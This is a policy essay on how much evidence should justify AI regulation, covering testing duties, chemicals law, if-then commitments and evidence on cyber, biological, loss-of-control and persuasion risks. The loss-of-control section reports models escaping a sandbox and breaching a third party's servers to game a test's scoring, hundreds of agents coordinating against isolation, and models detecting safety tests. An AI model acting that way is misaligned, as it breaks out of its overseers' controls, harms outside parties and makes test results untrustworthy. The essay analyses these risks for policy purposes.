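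The rules give different results only when the measure's cost is moderate. All of them would justify it at $5 million a year, and none would at $2 billion. This is one reason a cheap duty to test or report may need less evidence than a ban.

None of the rules determines which probabilities belong in the range, so a government still needs some test of plausibility to exclude invented dangers. Precautions also create risks, as Sunstein points out. Suppose the measure might delay a medicine, creating a yearly chance of up to 1 in 500 of a different trillion-dollar loss. Its worst expected cost is then $2.2 billion a year, compared with $1 billion for doing nothing, so under the most cautious rule on the list the government should now reject the precaution.

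## Why a duty to produce evidence may need less evidence

A duty to test or report may need less evidence than a ban, partly because it costs little and partly because it produces new evidence, whereas a ban has to rest on the evidence a government already has. A government can learn the most from testing when it knows little.

### Process and substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they claim that the same lack of understanding is a reason to pass process rules now.

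Their main example is a duty to register any AI system whose development exceeds a set cost or amount of computation. They admit that both can be poor guides to risk, so the duty would sometimes fall on a harmless project. That mistake would be serious if it led to a ban on release, but if it leads only to some extra paperwork, they consider the harm "practically negligible" compared with the risks that registration might help a government notice.

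They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports, and records of computing use and shutdown procedures. None requires anyone to name a danger in advance. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues also give a reason to think the evidence won't arrive without a duty. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 case against Ford as one where the company's internal messages about a risk counted against it. If a developer follows this advice, the more danger it suspects, the less evidence of danger it will produce. A legal duty to keep records takes away that choice. This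 is a strong argument against waiting for better evidence, because much of that evidence would have to come from companies with a reason not to create it.

However, whether a rule governs process or substance is a poor guide to how much evidence it needs. Suppose a law required developers to store their models' weights so securely that no foreign intelligence service could steal them. This would be a process rule, since it concerns how developers work. But Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its own safety policy, cites a RAND report that calls security at about that level "currently not possible". The rule could therefore stop development as surely as a ban. The distinction between evidence-producing and restrictive duties is a better guide. Casper and colleagues mostly propose evidence-producing duties, and on security they would only require developers to document what they do.

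### A break-even probability

A short calculation shows how much less evidence a test might need. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a test of one AI model. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the model has the danger the test looks for;
- *d* be the chance that the test detects the danger, if it is there, in time for someone to prevent the harm;
- *L* be the loss this would avert;
- *c* be the cost of the test;
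- *f* be the chance of a false alarm if the model is harmless;
- *D* be the cost of the delay that a false alarm causes.

The test averts an expected loss of *p·d·L*. It always costs *c*. If the model is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, the test also adds an expected delay cost of *f·D*. It therefore pays when:

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·D*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives the break-even probability:

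*p* > (*c* + *f·D*) / (*d·L* + *f·D*)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The loss is $100 billion. The test costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of detecting the danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm that causes $200 million in delay. The top of the fraction is then $20 million and the bottom is $50.01 billion, so the test pays if *p* is above about 1 in 2,500. A $50 billion ban certain to avert the same loss would pay only if *p* were above one half, which is about 1,250 times the test's threshold, even though the ban is twice as effective.

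The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the test caught only one dangerous model in 20, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 250. If it caught none, no probability would justify testing. For many diffuse dangers, such as the "other grave harms" in SB 1047, a test would catch close to none. Low cost is therefore a much better reason to test for named threats than for unnamed ones. Incident reports are more promising for unnamed dangers, since a company can report that something went wrong without having predicted it.

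Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probability estimates applies here too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as normal technology, they add that people can't be sure whether a given policy would make matters better or worse. The break-even calculation partly avoids the problem of estimating *p*, because it only requires judging whether *p* is above or below 1 in 2,500. Two people who put it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 can agree about the test even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. But the calculation doesn't resolve the uncertainty about a policy's effects, because the formula leaves out the harm the test could do if a reassuring result led people to trust a dangerous model.

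### Testing chemicals that "may present" a risk

Since Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, American law has required less evidence to order tests on a chemical than to restrict it. Under the original act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. It could order tests if it found that the chemical "may present" such a risk, that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. The companies that made or processed the chemical had to pay for the tests.

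In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a federal appeals court had to decide how much evidence the word "may" required. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use to make metal soaps and other industrial products. According to Chief Judge Wald's opinion for the court, the EPA had animal studies suggesting that the acid damaged the liver and caused fetal malformations, and others suggesting that similar chemicals caused cancer. No finished product contained the acid, but about 400 workers made or handled it and might get it on their skin. The manufacturers replied that workers wore gloves, and hired a consultant to survey glove use.

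The court held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, rejecting the manufacturers' argument that the agency had to show one was more likely than not. The EPA could infer from the way people worked that the acid touched their skin, without documenting a single instance. Wald drew on a report by the House committee that had considered the bill. The committee pointed out that an agency able to prove the risk ought to regulate the chemical and would not need to test it. In the same report, it ruled out tests based on "mere conjecture or speculation".

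Another appeals court had reached a similar result earlier that year in a case about a group of fluorine compounds. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the EPA had a basis for concern but too little evidence of toxicity and exposure to justify regulation, and this was enough to support an order to test. The agency's task, in a phrase Wald quotes, was to demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

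European judges drew nearly the same line in the Pfizer case when they excluded measures founded on "mere conjecture", but they were deciding whether to uphold a ban. The American statute required stronger evidence than that for a restriction. Both legal systems hold that conjecture is never enough, but they differ on what a government may do with evidence only slightly stronger than conjecture.

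### Duties triggered by quantity

Even the "may present" test requires an agency to find some evidence of danger before it can ask for more, but the American statute also provides a route without this requirement. Under govinfo's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures*, the EPA can require tests of a chemical that companies produce in substantial quantities if it also enters the environment in substantial quantities or people have significant exposure to it. The agency used this route for cumene, an industrial solvent and raw material. Judge Garwood, writing for the appeals court, noted that the EPA had made no finding that cumene might be dangerous. The court generally upheld the rule, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), although it faulted the agency's finding that cumene would reach rivers and lakes.

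The European Union relies on quantity more systematically. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company must register a chemical if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. The required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At 10 tonnes, for example, the company normally has to provide a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals, and at 100 tonnes a 90-day study. These requirements apply even if nobody suspects the chemical is harmful, whereas European authorities generally have to find an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a chemical.

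A compute threshold resembles a tonnage band because both let officials ask for information based on size alone. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical's quantity is part of its risk, while training compute is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. A thousand tonnes of a solvent will usually expose more people than one tonne.

### New chemicals

Under the rules for new chemicals, however, a lack of evidence can itself lead to restrictions. An American company must notify the EPA before it starts making a new chemical. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that, since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA must issue an order if it has too little information for a reasoned evaluation. The order prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. If the agency instead finds that the chemical is "not likely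 to present" such a risk, in the words of the statute published by govinfo, the company may go ahead. Similarly, a company that fails to register its chemical under REACH may not sell it.

An unreleased AI model is more like a new chemical than one that factories have used for decades. Supporters of holding models back until they pass a test can therefore cite a law that treats missing information about a new chemical as sufficient reason to restrict it. One reason to treat new products more strictly is that stopping a product is less disruptive before customers depend on it. But the EPA's reviewers can often compare a new chemical with known ones of similar structure. Model testers have fewer reliable comparisons, so missing information would be a much more common reason to hold back a model.

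Chemicals law therefore supports requiring less evidence to order a test than to restrict an established product, but it does not show that every restriction needs strong evidence of harm.

### What cheap duties may really cost

Opponents may reply that a test costs far more than $10 million. Casper and colleagues answer complaints about burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to even the most demanding items on their list. This suggests that the largest companies can afford them, but not that smaller ones can. The most informative tests are also the slowest. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biology, and found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

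Higher costs weaken the case for testing, but a test can still be worthwhile if the possible loss is very large. If the test in the example cost $100 million, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 450. If the loss were only $1 billion, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 25 at the original price and more than 1 in 5 at the higher price. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary harms.

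Facts are worthless if they change no decision, so *d* counts only the dangers that someone detects and then prevents. A compute report prevents nothing by itself, but it is useful if officials use it to choose which models to examine, or if they would otherwise have learned of a project too late. People other than the regulator can also act on evidence. If a test shows that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, hospitals and power companies can repair their systems before the model is released.

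Opponents also say, correctly, that a test becomes a restriction when it holds up a release. The next table shows how much this matters by keeping the same invented numbers but changing what happens to the release. In the second row, every model waits long enough to resolve any alarm, at a cost of $200 million. In the third row, any alarm, true or false, leads to the $50 billion ban.

| Measure | Cost if the model is harmless | Break-even probability |
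|---|---|---|
| Test, with a delay only after an alarm | $10 million, plus a 5% chance of $200 million | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Test, with every release on hold until it ends | $210 million | About 1 in 240 |
| Test, with a ban after any alarm | $10 million, plus a 5% chance of $50 billion | About 1 in 11 |
| Ban without a test | $50 billion | 1 in 2 |

Justifying a test with a ban attached takes more than 200 times the probability needed to justify a test that risks only a short delay, even though the laboratory work may be identical. A legislator who defends a compulsory review by saying that it only produces evidence is using the probability in the first row to justify a duty that belongs in the second or third. The order to test 2-ethylhexanoic acid belonged in the first row because it gave the companies up to 18 months to deliver results and did not forbid them to make the acid in the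 meantime.

### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer another way to grade measures, and it does not depend on probabilities. They wrote it in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that the dangers of AI could justify extraordinary government action. They identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

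- it restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not demonstrated;
- it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for those harms, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They would require more justification for a measure with more marks. They also consider a measure more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative could address the same risk. Here is a rough grading of some measures on their scale.

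| Measure | Restricts before harm is shown | Burdens those not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute report required by statute | No | Slightly | No |
| Voluntary government review under an executive order | Barely | Slightly | Partly |
| Compulsory review that can delay release | Yes, for weeks or months | Yes | No, if Congress passes it |
| Licence for every release | Yes, indefinitely | Yes | No, if Congress passes it |
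| Emergency order blocking a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary evaluations before release relatively low on the scale, and say these could give defenders more time to prepare. They worry more that controls would grow stricter over time, until the government licensed releases and restricted models whose weights anyone can download. They ask supporters of intervention to state in advance where they would stop.

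Their own historical examples show that such controls can loosen or tighten. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. By contrast, after terrorists began using dynamite, the public accepted wider government surveillance. Still, it is fair to ask for a stopping point, and a reporting duty can provide one fairly easily, because a statute can list what the report must contain and how officials may use it.

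Whether a measure has the mark of bypassing normal lawmaking depends on who adopts it. A ban that Congress passed after a long debate would not have it, while a presidential order inviting companies to volunteer for tests partly would. The mark about responsibility fits misuse by criminals best, because a developer is much closer to being responsible when its model carries out a cyberattack that nobody requested.

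Narayanan and Kapoor support some duties to produce evidence. In their essay on normal technology, they use the phrase "evidence-seeking policies" for rules that would help people monitor how others use AI and how it fails. They complain that researchers know strikingly little about what attackers do with AI, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, relies on news reports and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. They also support adverse event reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But they think it is hard to establish the risks of AI before people use it, so they support monitoring after release more strongly than compulsory testing beforehand.

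### If-then commitments

If-then commitments connect the two types of duty, because a test finding triggers a restriction agreed beforehand. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the capability that triggers new protections a "tripwire". Developers may not deploy, or in some cases even store, a model that has this capability until the protections are in place.

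In his example of a model that stands in for an expert adviser on weapons, he suggests the model might cross the tripwire if it gave someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a chance above 10% of making and releasing such a weapon. The developer would then have to keep the advice from determined users and store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

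People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the protections soon too, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. The rule also addresses the complaint about useless facts, because everyone knows beforehand what a positive result will lead to. It partly addresses the fear of creeping regulation as well, since officials who want a new restriction must point to a finding on the list.

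Karnofsky acknowledges that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a tripwire capability in a model, so he suggests a safety margin, with protections starting when tests show that the capability is near. He thinks the approach suits a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents, which make up much of what people mean by diffuse dangers. Some protections, such as strong security for model weights, could still help against dangers nobody has thought of because they are useful in many scenarios. He also expected voluntary promises to give way under commercial pressure unless regulation eventually replaced them.

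Anthropic's experience has tested the idea. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its models could by then pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a laboratory trial could show that the risk was high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

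In February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of its commitments with public goals it does not treat as binding. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The new policy thus requires Anthropic to produce more evidence but restricts its conduct less.

Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross. He also thought that rigid commitments had drawn effort towards a few prominent security measures, perhaps at the expense of routine ones, and that the company's risk assessments had come under distorting pressure. This last problem is serious for any if-then rule, because a developer that must stop work if it finds a danger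 has a reason not to find it, much like the company whose lawyers tell it not to write the danger down.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the LessWrong forum argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

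A statute would meet the critics' objection, because a company cannot amend the law by itself. It could also reduce the distorting pressure by having someone other than the developer run or check the tests. Some results would still be ambiguous, and legislators would have to decide what follows from them. When Anthropic faced an ambiguous result in 2025, it adopted safeguards that it could add at reasonable cost and kept its models on the market. A law could likewise require affordable safeguards when a result fails to rule out the danger, and allow officials to block a release only when the result confirms the danger.

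## How the evidence differs from threat to threat

A law that ties safeguards to test results needs conclusive tests, and for some dangers such tests hardly exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

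More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. They don't say which of the two mistakes is worse or recommend specific policies. In their 2026 assessment, the evidence is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while for risks that depend on future abilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They considered only work published before December 2025, which excludes the trials and incidents of 2026.

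The dilemma is less severe when good evidence can arrive before the harm does. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can speed up its collection. Researchers can simulate a cyberattack on a computer but not a slow loss of human influence, so the answers for these two threats are very different.

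Evidence about a danger can bear on four separate questions:

- whether a model has the ability that the danger requires;
- whether a person or a model would use that ability to do harm;
- what harm has already occurred;
- which steps on the way to catastrophe nobody has yet observed.

Good evidence on one question can be nearly useless on another. For example, knowing that a locksmith can open most front doors does very little to help the police predict how many houses he will burgle.

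### Cyberattack

Much of the best evidence of ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It sets them "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden item, and larger simulations called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

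One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office systems.

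A month later these results were out of date. AISI had received a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also measures the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to about sixfold. The two newest models beat both trends, but it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limits.

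The ranges were easier targets than most real networks. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but not to doubt that it had these abilities, since it means that at least two companies had built models with them.

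Later evidence involves software that its maker defends carefully. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, a group used ChatGPT in October 2026 to build a complete attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. Because people used the model as a tool, the case shows what AI can add to human effort but not what a model can do alone. In December, the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried a headline about OpenAI's models passing what was supposedly the hardest British cybersecurity test. The headline is weak evidence by itself, though it is consistent with the trend.

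There is also good evidence that people use these abilities to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers associated with governments use general-purpose AI in their operations. Models have also attacked outsiders without being instructed to. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company's servers during a test, and there was at least one similar disclosure that summer.

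The known damage is still far short of a catastrophe. Baker Botts noted that by November the leading laboratories had disclosed no incident with losses above $1 billion. In October, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #192* that most of the important recent hacks came from people who test security for a living or report the flaws they find. One such team got into Anthropic's internal Slack workspace. He expects criminals to catch up eventually. The public record may also understate hostile use, because spies, unlike testers, hide their successful hacks.

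In December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz put off full coverage until the situation became clearer, but he drew the lesson that AI will gain abilities nobody thought to list in advance. If he is right, a law that names "cyberattack" will hold up better than one that lists particular methods.

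Nobody has observed an AI-driven attack that does lasting damage to well-defended critical systems, such as a national power grid, faster than their operators can repair it. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is also unsettled whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Evidence about cyber threats can arrive quickly, though, which bears on the FAS's question about timing. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model.

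### Biological weapons

Models do very well on computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the best model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. In another study, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. On the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology with software, leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot successfully followed to assemble DNA.

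A weapon has to be physically made, so the most relevant evidence comes from a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-novice trial whose results had surprised the forecasters. The participants attended 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind that scientists use to carry genes. Random assignment gave 77 participants access to the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual filters on dangerous topics, and left 76 with only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the sequence.

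Nine successes are too few to show that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real and worrying effect.

The researchers therefore also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate by a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Other results also suggest that it helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with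 55.3% of the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The combined analysis deserves somewhat less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial ended.

The upper end of the range is the most useful number for a legislator because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not, on average, give novices close to the fivefold improvement that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine.

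The models often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had the models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that they would have helped.

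The participants' work was easier than a terrorist's in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, never had to obtain dangerous materials and practised the steps as separate tasks. But a terrorist could take longer than eight weeks, use a newer model or already know some biology. Chan and colleagues think people with university training may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. According to an analysis they cite, trials like this one understate the risk, because hands-on skill matters less than people assume and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus. Showing that a model gives accurate guidance is still weaker evidence than showing that a novice can follow it successfully.

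Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates that year, and they wrote markedly better plans for a biological attack with its models than with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. In November the AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which people could already use. This comparison was sensible because it measured marginal risk. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. As Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, the trial was too small for statistically significant results, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

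For biology, the evidence dilemma is most severe during this delay between running a trial and publishing its results. The novices in the trial worked from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, when newer models had replaced most of those tested. Meanwhile, several developers, including Anthropic in 2025, have added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

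Evidence on intent is also poor, because would-be attackers are rare. Baker Botts found no disclosed AI incident that had caused widespread deaths. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The closest result they cite is one in which scientists used AI-written genomes to make 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria. Nobody has observed a novice making a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, and an attack would require several further steps, such as growing the pathogen in quantity and releasing it effectively.

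### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

Both sides of the argument now cite an incident that happened five months later. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on a Stanford panel's five-yearly study, reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, without their usual protections. The models got out of the isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They did this in an attempt to cheat on the test, without being told to.

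METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the incident in August 2026. About 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model that can take actions on a computer, were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

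This incident is better evidence of what a model would do than most earlier examples of misbehaviour, which came from situations researchers had set up to tempt models. The agents entered the servers of a real company that had no part in the test. Isolation, one of the main protections developers rely on when examining a dangerous model, also failed.

People disagree about whether the attack bears on catastrophe. Those who doubt it can point out that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed their safeguards, so it is not very surprising that they hacked the wrong target. The agents acted to get a better score on a test and, on METR's account, not to gain power. People detected the attack and moved to contain it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such misbehaviour is an engineering problem.

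Those who take it more seriously reply that the argument for catastrophe depended on a model pursuing some ordinary goal by means that its developer had not authorised and would have forbidden, as the agents did. It never required a model to want power for its own sake. The messages between the agents also matter, because a developer may plan to contain one misbehaving copy, or to have some copies watch others, and both plans are weaker if hundreds of copies can cooperate without permission.

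How far the incident should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives loss of control a 1% chance. She thinks an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if the danger is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Since the incident is three times as likely if the danger is real, her estimate should rise to about 3%. If she instead thinks careless testing made such an incident 80% likely even in a world where AI never escapes control, her estimate should rise only to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented for illustration. People mostly agree on the facts of July, but they disagree about how surprising those facts should have been to someone who thinks AI is a normal technology.

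The incident is strong evidence for the early steps of the pathway, in which a model acts without authorization and gets past the barriers around it, but weak evidence for the later ones. Nobody has observed an AI system that obtains its own money and computers, keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down, and holds out against people determined to stop it.

Evidence on this danger has an unusual weakness, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. According to a report carried by AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, since a model that believes it is in an exercise might treat a real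 company's server as part of it. Biologists have no equivalent problem, because a pathogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

### Mass manipulation

Until recently it was unclear whether AI could persuade people better than a skilled and motivated human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

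The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than that. Professional fundraisers from a British firm did slightly worse than the debaters. When the debaters returned after practising for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, it still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

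The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of plausible material, not from special insight into the listener. That is somewhat reassuring about mind control, but less so about honesty in politics, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

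In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, between five and ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. On a new decision about donating, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect.

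A government worried about manipulation should probably take the September result more seriously than the original lead. An average shift of 1.9 points might matter if it reached a whole electorate, although the scale measures agreement rather than votes. But a campaign would have to get millions of unpaid people to talk to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, while its rivals did the same. The effect could matter more just before a vote, when it would have less time to fade, or if people talked to the same system every day. The experiments measured the effect of a single conversation, so they can't establish what years of daily use would do.

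Some evidence comes from actual use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations. Bengio and colleagues describe AI manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

The clearest harm so far is fraud. According to Infobae, the Stanford panel cites FBI figures that put American losses from internet scams and crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and attributes much of the increase to AI. If AI caused a quarter of that increase of about $4.3 billion, the damage exceeded the $1 billion at which Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model. However, fraud isn't on the bill's list of dangers. Tricking someone into sending money with a cloned voice also works differently from persuading them with an argument about policy, so these losses are weak evidence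 of whether AI can sway a nation.

Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has decided an election or produced a large, lasting change in public opinion. Such an effect would be hard to detect because many other things also influence voters. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies building the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for. A test of a model's persuasiveness would not reveal whether a company had done this.

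### Gradual social damage

The question about ability is poorly suited to this danger because, on the accumulative account, ordinary use is enough to cause it and no single model has to do anything remarkable. That use is well documented, but its combined effect is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

The best data are on work. Infobae reports a Stanford estimate, cited by the panel, for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the job, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less affected jobs. But Anthropic found no extra unemployment in the affected occupations, only slower hiring of young people, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. These findings can all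 be true. A graduate whom no software company hires may take a different job or stay at university, and so not count as unemployed. Employers may also have cut junior posts for reasons unrelated to AI.

Experiments give some evidence about behaviour. In one that the panel cites, people who talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them became less willing to resolve a conflict and more certain that they were right, and they preferred its answers. In another, the share of people who acted honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12% when they could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal such as making more money. Bengio and colleagues add early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. These are real effects on individuals over short periods. It is unknown whether they grow over the years or fade as people get used to the technology, but the steep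 decline in Hackenburg's follow-up is a reason not to assume that they last.

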